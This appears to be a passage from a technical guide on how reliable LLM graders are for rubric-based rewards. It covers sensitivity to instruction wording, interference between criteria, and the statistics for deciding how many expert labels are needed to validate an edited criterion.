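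*JudgeSense* tested 25 graders on 880 items in four tasks. Each grader judged each item under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The table leaves out graders that were too noisy to interpret.

| Task | Possible answers | Graders | Average excess sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
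| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

The excess is a squared difference, so any effect of wording makes it greater than zero, even one too small to matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the threshold for an excess that matters at 2 points, after seeing the first grader's results. Only coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold after they accounted for the fact that models from the same developer tend to behave alike.

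Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers grouped the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Yes-or-no criteria should therefore be steadier than graded ones, though partly because they hide small shifts. If a rewording lowers a grader's estimated probability of a pass from 0.9 to 0.6, the verdict is still a pass, but the reward would change in a system like OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which uses the probabilities themselves.

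The factual-accuracy task is the closest match to a yes-or-no criterion. Excess sensitivity on that task ranged from 1.2 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B to 14.0 for Magistral Small, which would mean 2 to 28 extra changed verdicts on the 200 cough responses. Because graders vary this much, a general allowance for wording is not very useful, and developers have to measure their own grader. *JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its instruction pairs were equivalent.

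In an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, one instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate. A grader that answered both this instruction and its counterpart correctly therefore seemed to contradict itself. The researchers recognized the flaw because every grader changed its answers at nearly the same rate, which suggested a fault in the test. Rewording "advises the user to see a doctor" as "fails to advise the user to see a doctor" would cause the same problem unless the developers also reversed the verdicts.

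Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report much larger effects. They gave five models an original grading prompt and four paraphrases for each task, using 12 datasets. They measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when they ran one fixed prompt five times on 100 samples per model. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their results table, though their text gives 0.24. Ten people who rated 650 items under the same set of instructions reached 0.80.

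Some of that instability may be a correct response to differences in meaning. For example, one prompt uses "understandable" where its paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard. Three annotators who compared each pair of prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, which is high but leaves room for such differences. The human raters' agreement was 0.80, so these differences probably don't explain the whole drop. For a yes-or-no criterion, the *JudgeSense* figures are still a better guide, because its paraphrases are closer and it measures each grader's noise on the same items.

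The Prompt Lottery study also shows why overall agreement with human ratings is a poor test of sensitivity to phrasing. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the original prompt's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best paraphrase's, even though changing the wording often changed an item's score. Reinforcement learning uses the individual scores, so two wordings with similar correlations could still reward different responses.

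### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Even changes too small to be considered edits can affect grading. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) tested seven models with three variants of each grading prompt: one with typos in five words, one with three added line breaks and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. In this study, each graded response corresponds to a student and each version of the prompt to a question.

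The statistical model estimates one underlying quality for each response from its scores under all four versions of the prompt. For each version, the researchers measured how widely that quality varies among responses with the same score. Their consistency measure is the standard deviation of this spread across the four versions, divided by its mean. They regard a value below 0.10 as acceptable. No language model met both this standard and a second one for measurement error on every criterion.

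When GPT-4o-mini graded summaries, the value was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for consistency with the source, so a grader's stability on one criterion is weak evidence of its stability on another. But the study tried only one variant of each kind, so a single unlucky synonym could produce a high value.

More detailed instructions usually made the graders steadier. For the naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 0.28 with the original prompt to 0.10 with a detailed prompt and 0.01 with a detailed prompt plus step-by-step reasoning. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity on all five dialogue criteria. An edit that adds detail may change the grader's sensitivity as well as its standard, so measurements made with the old criterion no longer apply.

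Choi and colleagues excluded whole-sentence paraphrases because they consider a restructured prompt a new instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, most rubric edits also create a new instrument, which is a good reason to repeat the measurement after each edit.

### Edits that help one grader and not another

A change in wording may also improve a grader's agreement with people. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues tested several rubric edits in essay scoring and instruction following in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). The graders were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, so the results are better evidence of how unevenly an edit can work than of how current graders would respond. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank all responses in the same order and about 0 when their rankings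 are unrelated.

The table shows results for one essay assignment. The grader scored all criteria in one prompt, then each criterion in its own prompt, and then each in its own prompt with three example essays and more context.

| Criterion | Grader | Together | Separate | Separate, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 |
| Ideas | Llama | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
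| Organization | GPT-4o | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 |
| Organization | Llama | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |

Adding examples and context improved GPT-4o's agreement on all three criteria. It made no difference to Llama's agreement on the ideas criterion and lowered it on the other two. On another assignment, the same kind of edit slightly raised Llama's agreement, so the effect depends on the task as well as the grader.

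The examples also had to suit the criterion. In the instruction-following task, each response had its own yes-or-no questions, so the examples came with different questions from the ones the grader had to answer. Adding them barely changed agreement for GPT-4o (0.464 to 0.471) and lowered it a little for Llama (0.445 to 0.426). Cutting the 10 to 18 examples in the overall essay rubrics to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two assignments and raised it on the third. The researchers suggest that explanations may matter more than examples, since only the two rubrics where agreement fell had explanations with their examples.

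In all these tests, the human raters used the original rubrics and only the graders received the edited ones. This is a fair way to test an edit meant to express the same standard more clearly. But if the edit changes the standard, a rise in agreement with the old ratings could mean that the grader is not applying the change.

### Effects on criteria that nobody edited

Many graders check several criteria in one prompt, so editing one criterion may change the verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls it *rubric interference* when the verdict on a criterion depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. The researchers compared verdicts from separate prompts with those from a joint prompt. They also tried using fewer criteria, changing their order, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

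On HealthBench conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. With nine criteria per conversation, independent mismatches would leave about 34% of conversations (0.887⁹) fully matching, which is close to the observed figure. Run-to-run noise can't explain the mismatches, since every model gave the same verdict on repeated runs at least 98% of the time.

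Interference grew with the number of criteria. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's scores when it graded criteria separately and when it graded them together rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. In one example, a smaller Qwen model scored an answer that had no citations 3 out of 5 for factual support when it graded that criterion alone. When it graded the criteria together, its explanation was harsher and the score fell to 2.

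For the cough rubric, adding "and says how soon" to the doctor criterion might make the grader judge the whole response more strictly and fail it on "names a likely cause". That criterion has a weight of 3 out of 10, so the response would lose 0.3 of its reward even though the edit didn't change that criterion. Every verdict on an unedited criterion is a must-hold case, and developers can check these verdicts without new labels. They count how many change after the edit and compare that with how many change when they reword the doctor criterion without changing its meaning. The same check is needed when developers add, remove or reorder criteria.

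### Separate prompts, several wordings and fixed specifications

Grading each criterion in a separate prompt eliminates interference between criteria but requires more calls to the grader. It also usually improves agreement with people. In the instruction-following task, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement was 0.464 with separate prompts and 0.167 with a joint one, and Llama's figures were almost the same. *RubricEval* found a similar advantage for GPT-4.1.

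But grading each criterion separately isn't necessarily more accurate. In the interference study, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench 72.9% of the time with separate prompts and 77.3% with a joint prompt, though GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference. Related criteria may sometimes give a grader useful context.

The same study trained graders to give the same verdicts in a joint prompt as they had given in separate prompts. The share of scientific questions on which all of Qwen3-8B's scores matched rose from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the share stayed at 36%. This training keeps the lower cost of joint grading, but it produces a new grader that the developers have to validate.

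Separate prompts don't make scores less sensitive to the wording of the criterion itself. One remedy is to grade each response under several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues found that averaging scores over five wordings raised the correlation with human ratings on three datasets, from 0.42 to 0.54, from 0.47 to 0.55 and from 0.49 to 0.54. Taking the score that more than half the wordings agreed on gave higher correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. However, that method gives no score when there is no majority, and a reward needs a score for every response. When the researchers used the average for those cases, the result was better than plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

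Using five wordings also costs five times as much as using one. The researchers reduced this to about twice as much by training a small classifier to predict which items need more than one wording. They did not compare five wordings with five runs of the same prompt, so part of the gain may come from grading each item more times. After an edit, all five wordings have to include the new requirement. If one wording leaves out the timing, a response without a time can still earn a fifth of the credit.

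Another remedy is to stop the grader from reinterpreting the rubric each time. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose RULERS, a system in which a language model first turns the rubric into a detailed checklist with rules about evidence. The system then locks the checklist and stores a digital fingerprint of it so that any later change can be detected. For each response, the grader marks every item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the marks into a final score.

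RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with GPT-4o-mini on argumentative essays, compared with 0.56 for the best rival method and 0.68 for RULERS without the locked checklist. Locking the checklist helped on all four datasets, but each gain was less than 1.5 times its standard error, so the evidence for that step alone is modest. The scores also stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric, though they tested this only with GPT-4o-mini.

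A locked checklist makes grading steadier between rubric edits but makes the edits more complicated. If developers change the rubric and forget to update the checklist, the grader keeps applying the old criterion. If they generate a new checklist, the model may also rephrase items that nobody meant to change. It is probably safer to change only the affected items by hand and rerun the must-hold cases. The 200 human scores may also be out of date, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a new rubric or scoring convention may require recalibration. They also warn that a vague rubric can produce an equally vague checklist.

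### A stable grader can be wrong

None of these remedies makes a verdict correct. In *JudgeSense*, a grader that is wrong about every item gets a perfect score for stability if it makes the same mistakes under both wordings. Claude Sonnet repeated its coherence scores 99.0% of the time but matched the human ratings on 45.2% of summaries. That was the highest match rate of the 25 graders, and always answering "4" would have matched 34.8% of the time.

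After an edit, the most stable grader or wording may not be the best one. A grader that ignores the phrase "and says how soon" may have no excess sensitivity, while one that applies it may grade "see a doctor soon" inconsistently. Developers should therefore first compare wordings against the expert labels on the must-change and must-hold cases, and use stability only to choose among those that do well.

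## How many expert labels are enough

The number of labels developers need depends on their goal, which may be to show that the grader rarely misjudges must-change cases, to learn which of two wordings works better, or to report what share of a model's responses really meet the new criterion. Developers need far more labels to show that a grader is good than to expose a gross fault. A stale grader gets every must-change case wrong, so ten cases will expose it, and Asgari and colleagues needed only 36 labeled reports to repair a checklist that failed almost every correct report.

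### Putting a limit on the error rate

If the grader agrees with the experts on 45 of 50 responses, the agreement rate is 90%, but a different 50 responses could easily have given 84% or 94%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If developers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval runs from about 79% to 96% for 45 of 50, and from about 85% to 93% for 180 of 200, which is also 90%. Four times as many labels make the interval roughly half as wide.

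These are Wilson intervals, which Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends for small sets of pass-fail data on the basis of simulations. The simpler textbook method, which adds and subtracts the same margin, is unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. In an example from Yan (2025), *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a product must have a defect rate below 5%, and reviewers find defects in 3% of its outputs. The textbook interval reaches 5.4% with 200 outputs but only 4.7% with 400, so with 400 the product seems to meet the requirement. But the Wilson interval for 12 defects in 400 outputs reaches 5.2%, so even 400 labels are too few to show that the product meets it.

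If a grader judges 59 randomly chosen must-change cases without a mistake, developers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such cases is below 5%. A grader with a true error rate of 5% would judge *n* cases in a row correctly with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59.

| Must-change cases, all judged correctly | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
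| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A test that allows no errors will reject many good graders. A grader with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of grading 59 cases without a mistake. Developers can allow one error if they label 93 cases, or two if they label 124, and still claim an error rate below 5%. With 124 cases, the same grader passes 87% of the time. Developers have to choose the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases after each mistake until the result looks acceptable would give a bad grader extra chances to pass.

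### Finding 59 must-change cases

If the edit changes the correct verdict on a tenth of responses, a random sample of about 590 responses will yield 59 must-change cases on average, but often slightly fewer. To be 95% sure of getting 59, developers would have to label roughly 720.

An edit that only tightens the criterion needs fewer labels, because all the must-change cases are among the old passes. If 60% of responses passed the old criterion, one old pass in six is a must-change case, and about 354 labels are enough.

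A targeted search further reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are must-change cases. A keyword search flags 1,800 responses that passed before the edit but don't seem to name a time, and half of these are must-change cases. Experts label a random 120 of the flagged responses and a random 82 of the other 8,200. Those 202 labels should include about 61 must-change cases.

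This sample heavily overrepresents flagged responses, so developers have to weight the results. Each labeled response in the flagged group stands for 15 responses (1,800 ÷ 120), and each of the others stands for 100. If the grader is wrong on six flagged responses and one other, its raw error rate is 7 in 202, or 3.5%. The weighted estimate is (6 × 15 + 1 × 100) ÷ 10,000, or 1.9%. More than half of that estimate comes from a single response, so weighting reduces the number of labels needed but can make the overall estimate unstable.

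The smaller sample from outside the search is still necessary. In this example the search misses 100 must-change cases, and the grader may do worse on those because they contain misleading words. If the grader got all 100 wrong, its error rate on must-change cases could be as high as 14%, even after a perfect score on the 60 flagged ones. *AI Evals*, a guide by the consultant Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, similarly recommends targeted sampling for rare failures while keeping some random cases in every batch.

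### Comparing two wordings

Suppose the developers have two candidate wordings of the new criterion and 100 expert labels. The grader agrees with the experts on 90 responses under wording A and 96 under wording B. The separate intervals are 83% to 94% and 90% to 98%. Comparing these intervals ignores the fact that the grader judged the same responses under both wordings, so their overlap doesn't rule out using the labels to choose between the wordings.

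*McNemar's test* uses only the responses on which exactly one wording gives the correct verdict. If the two wordings are equally good, each of these responses is like a fair coin toss between them. Suppose wording B corrects five of wording A's errors and makes no new ones. The chance that five fair tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/32), or 6.25%, which is too high to meet the usual 5% threshold. With six corrections, the chance is 2 × (1/64), or 3.1%, which meets it.

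| Errors that B corrects | Errors that B introduces | Exact test | Mid-p version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 18.0% | 11.8% |

In the last three rows, B has the same net gain of six responses, but the evidence gets weaker as the number of new errors rises. Run-to-run noise adds changes in both directions, so it takes more labels to show the same improvement when the grader is noisy.

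The exact test is somewhat too strict with small samples. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, and with it five corrections are enough. Arawjo found in simulations that the mid-p version is the better default for small evaluations. Either version is reasonable if the developers choose it before they see the verdicts.

If wording B corrects 5% of verdicts and introduces no errors, 120 labels will show six corrections on average. Developers need about 160 labels for an 80% chance of seeing at least six. Testing must-change and must-hold cases separately keeps six corrections in one group from cancelling out six new errors in the other. Both wordings must also express the same requirement, or the expert labels will be right for only one of them.

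### Correcting a reported pass rate

When developers report that a model meets the new criterion on 70% of responses, they usually mean that the grader passed 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adjust such figures with a formula from medical screening. The formula requires the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of expert-passed responses that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of expert-failed responses that it fails. These equal one minus the false-fail rate and one minus the false-pass rate, respectively.

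The grader's passes include most of the good responses and some of the bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 70%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the true rate is 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or 67%. If an edit lowers the specificity to 60% and nothing else changes, the true rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or 55%. A team that reused its old error rates would overstate the model's performance by 12 percentage points.

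A stale grader is the extreme case. In the example with 200 cough responses, it made no mistakes under the old criterion, so correcting with the old error rates leaves the pass rate at 60%. Its specificity under the new criterion is 80%, and with that value the formula gives the true rate of 50%. Lee and colleagues assume that the same grader and prompt produced both the verdicts being corrected and those used to measure the error rates. Editing a criterion breaks that assumption even if the grading model stays the same.

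Measuring the two rates takes a fair number of labels. In one of their examples, about 200 are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but that example is unusually favorable. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it passes 30% of responses, so the corrected pass rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the same grader passes 50% of responses, the corrected rate is 33%, and their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide from 200 labels. Narrowing it to 10 points would take almost 900. When they applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses, the average intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide.

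The same number of labels gives a more precise estimate if developers divide them well between responses that experts pass and responses that experts fail. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each, roughly estimate both error rates, and then collect more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Their correction stays unbiased when the labeled set has a different pass rate from the responses being corrected, so an even split does not introduce bias. But the failing responses must still be typical of those the grader sees in ordinary use. If developers fill that half with must-change cases, a stale grader's specificity will appear much lower than it is in ordinary use.

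It is sometimes better to ignore the grader and have experts label a random sample. When the true pass rate is 50%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the same number of direct labels. When the true pass rate is 90%, the threshold rises to about 93%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

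### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same two inputs more simply. The grader judges a large set of responses, and experts label a random sample of them. The developers subtract the experts' pass rate on the sample from the grader's, then subtract that difference from the grader's pass rate on the large set. Suppose the grader passes 70% of 2,000 responses. In the sample of 100, it passes 72 and the experts pass 68. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 4 points too high, so the estimated expert pass rate for all 2,000 is 66%.

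A refinement called power tuning weights the grader's verdicts by an amount the developers estimate from the labeled sample. When the verdicts are uninformative, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the expert labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this approach is always more precise than the correction based on error rates. The table applies the paper's formulas to the grader with 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity and an observed pass rate of 70%. It assumes 200 randomly sampled expert labels and a practically unlimited number of grader verdicts.

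| Method | Margin of error on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ±6.5 points |
| Correction from error rates | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 points |
| The same, with power tuning | ±4.2 points |

The extra precision from prediction-powered inference depends on choosing the labeled examples at random. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labeled set's true pass rate differs from the full set's, a difference their own method tolerates. If developers deliberately fill a test set with boundary cases, they can't use it as the labeled set unless they weight it.

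How much the grader helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo gives the number of labels that experts alone would need for the same precision:

effective labels = *n* ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

where *n* is the number of expert labels and *N* the number of responses the grader judged. In his simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each label worth about one and a half, and 0.6 made it worth about 2.3. Below 0.2 the grader was hardly worth using. For pass-fail verdicts, 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and 0.2 to about 0.43. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a case near the bottom of this range. Human and model preferences were only weakly correlated, and the tuned method improved on human labels only marginally.

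The grader in the table has a ρ² of 0.60. If its specificity falls to 60% after an edit, ρ² falls to 0.36. Developers who planned their labeling around the old figure would get a less precise estimate than they expected.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows developers how to calculate the number of expert labels they need before collecting any. In the paper's two-stage design, the grader judges every response, and experts then label a subsample drawn with probabilities the developers set. Because those probabilities are known, the estimate remains valid even if the grader predicts the expert labels badly. If a study would need 200 expert labels without a grader, it would need only 65 with 2,000 grader verdicts and a squared correlation of 0.70. More verdicts could lower that number only to 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60.

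Developers can label more heavily where the grader is less reliable, but the benefit is modest. In Kim's examples, this saved up to 12.9% of labels when the squared correlation was 0.8 for one group of responses and 0.1 for another, and barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the labels badly has a larger effect. One design needed 94 labels with the best division, but 195 when labeling was concentrated on the group where the grader was already reliable.

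Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each condition in a comparison, and his software doesn't report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. A small sample can also miss the grader's errors by chance, and if the grader agrees with the experts on all 30 responses, the method treats it as perfect. He suggests adding two invented cases to the sample, one false pass and one false fail, so that the interval allows for errors the sample didn't contain.

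The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with pass-fail data, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce false findings about 37% of the time, against an intended 5%. He also constructed an example in which a judge agreed closely with human scores but was biased toward long answers. Instructions to write plainly had shortened the answers, and the judge's raw scores showed no benefit from the instructions. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points on a 25-point scale. Similarly, if a rubric edit makes a model's answers longer or more formal, a grader's bias toward such answers can distort a before-and-after comparison.

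These methods correct an average but not the individual rewards. With a ρ² of 0.67, even the stale grader would be useful for estimating how many responses meet the new criterion.

### More responses or more experts

With a budget of 300 labels, developers could have experts label 300 responses once each or 100 responses three times each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites a theoretical result that, for binary comparisons under certain assumptions, it can be better to spend a large budget on labeling more items than on labeling the same ones again. Labeling more items suits a comparison between two rubric wordings, because an expert's random mistakes are as likely to hurt one wording as the other.

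Requiring a grader to match all 59 expert labels is a poor way to test whether its error rate is below a limit, because the labels can be wrong too. If each expert gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of responses, a perfect grader would match 59 single labels only 0.2% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three independent experts reduces label errors to 2.8%, but a perfect grader would still match all 59 only 19% of the time. Experts therefore have to adjudicate the disagreements first. They should also review a random sample of the agreements, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the grader's score but can't lower it.

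Labels on similar responses contain less information than the same number of labels on unrelated ones. GRPO produces several responses to each prompt, and a grader that misjudges one of them may well misjudge the others. If experts label *m* responses to each prompt and the grader's errors on them have a correlation of *r*, the standard adjustment divides the number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 25 prompts, 8 responses to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 labels contain about as much information as 44 independent ones. Taking one response from each of 200 prompts avoids the problem. Written test cases can also be too similar, so 59 variants of six original responses don't amount to 59 independent cases.

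Adding model judges is a poor substitute for adding experts, because the models' errors are correlated too. Li and colleagues had 32 models label three sets of language-inference problems. Measured by how their errors coincided, the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

If several experts label the same responses, developers can test whether the grader could replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one expert at a time and calculates the share of items on which the grader agrees with the remaining experts at least as well as the excluded expert does. It also calculates the share on which the excluded expert agrees with them at least as well as the grader does. The grader beats that expert if its share is significantly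 higher than the expert's share minus a margin, which allows for the grader's lower cost. The grader passes the test if it beats at least half the experts.

The recommended margin for experts is 0.2. With that margin, the best model usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. In three of the ten datasets it never passed, no matter how many items the researchers used.

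A margin of 0.2 is too large for checking a narrow edit. If 100 random responses include 10 must-change cases, and three experts always agree, the stale grader loses to each expert on 10 responses and ties on 90. It trails by only 0.1, so it passes easily, and it would also pass with 50 responses. Developers who use this test need to choose a smaller margin or run it only on the must-change cases, where the stale grader loses every time.

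*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, handles this better. It also doesn't require the same people to label every item, a condition that 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so if the experts agree perfectly, no loss is allowed and the stale grader fails. About 100 items with three labels each are often enough. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

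### Reusing a test set

These calculations assume that the labels did not influence the wording being tested. Suppose developers try ten wordings, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 100 responses. If the wordings' errors are independent, the best score will be about 95% on average. In practice, wordings share many errors, so the inflation is smaller, but the best score still overstates that wording's true accuracy.

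Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, use a standard bound for choosing among candidate panels of judges. The possible loss from picking the wrong panel grows with √(log *k* ÷ *n*), where *k* is the number of candidates and *n* is the number of labels used to choose between them. Because of the logarithm, the number of labels needed grows slowly as candidates are added. Under the usual form of this bound, measuring ten wordings as reliably as one takes about 62% more labels, and measuring a hundred takes a little over twice as many as measuring one.

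The bound assumes that developers write all the candidates before looking at any results, so it doesn't cover wording they revise after reading the grader's mistakes. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. If the held-out set shows that the wording fits only the cases developers tuned it on, *AI Evals* recommends a new, untouched test set for the next attempt.

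Fresh cases alone don't solve the problem. A grader with a true error rate of 5% will make no mistakes on 59 must-change cases about 5% of the time. If developers test five such graders, each on 59 new cases, and accept any with a perfect score, there is a 22% chance that they accept at least one.

When a rubric is edited repeatedly, some labels become less useful faster than others. Each edit creates new must-change cases, which experts have to label anyway. Developers are tempted to keep the same must-hold cases indefinitely, and after several rounds a good score on them may only mean that everyone has learned to avoid those particular failures. Replacing some of the must-hold cases at each edit would limit this problem.

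### Practitioners' rules of thumb

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure a model judge has to detect. They suggest using 10–20% of the labels as possible examples in the prompt, 40–45% to refine the judge and 40–45% for one final test. When possible, the refining and final sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. The final set then needs at least 60 labels. Even if it gets 45% of the total, that requires about 133 labels, so 100 labels are too few to meet this target.

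Yan recommends at least 200 labels, including 50 to 100 failures, and holds out a quarter of the labels for testing. The final test would then contain only about 12 to 25 failures.

These numbers are sensible for ordinary validation. A grader that catches all 50 failures in a final test probably has a false-pass rate below 6%, and one that catches 30 out of 30 probably has a rate below 10%. But the rules concern failures in general, and a rubric edit affects only some of them. In the cough example, a fifth of the responses that fail the new criterion are must-change cases, so 50 failures would include about ten. Ten cases are enough to expose a grader that ignores the edit, but a grader that usually applies it could get all ten right and still have an error rate of up to 26% on must-change cases.

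Developers could keep the same labeling budget but use it on different cases. When an edit only tightens a criterion, experts can spend nearly all their time on responses that passed under the old rubric. If a search raises the share of these responses whose grade must change to half, 120 new labels will supply about 60 such cases for the final test.

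## Rules for accepting or rejecting an edit

After testing an edited criterion, developers must decide whether to use it in training. Some systems leave that decision to models. In *MetaRubric*, which revises criteria during training, a second model approves a revision only if it preserves the original requirement, its severity and whether meeting it earns or loses points. The second model is also instructed to reject wording that introduces a new target. This check is sensible for clarifications, but it would block an edit such as "and says how soon", which adds a requirement on purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, also leave acceptance entirely to models, and report better results on preference benchmarks and in later training.

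Such gains suggest that model-approved revisions can improve rubrics on average, but they are weak evidence that a particular edit conveys its intended meaning. To judge a single edit without new expert labels, developers would need another signal, and the cheapest is agreement among several graders.

### Agreement among graders

When graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a rewrite that resolves the disagreement improves the criterion. They took 75 criteria from the rubrics of three datasets and had five graders from three companies apply them to a development sample. An editor model then rewrote the most disputed criteria in each rubric without seeing any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of criteria drawn at random from the rest. Before the main run, Han and Kim decided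 to count a rise in agreement among graders only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Agreement among graders, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among graders, compared with the random edits | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
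| Dialogue (USR) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Only the two increases for news summaries met the standard. For those summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria brought the graders closer together, while rewriting random ones did not. None of the changes in agreement with people was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The interval for news summaries ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small real gain is possible. The HealthBench result is less informative because the editor rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the cases.

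Han and Kim point out that the editor had no information about which reading of a criterion the human raters had used. Suppose the five graders split over "see a doctor soon", and the editor adds "any mention of urgency counts" to settle the question. The graders will then agree with one another, but they will all be wrong if the people who wrote the criterion had decided that "soon" is too vague.

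Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it contains no follow-up questions for the user. In preliminary tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an invented response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku's verdict was a pass even though its explanation ended with the correct conclusion, that the response should fail.

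Disagreement among graders seems more useful for removing criteria than for rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion by how often all the graders agree on it. If they agree on *a* of *n* responses, the score is (*a* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), and the strictest version of the method drops criteria that score below 0.80. With 20 responses, a criterion needs full agreement on at least 17 to stay. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the kappa between the graders' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

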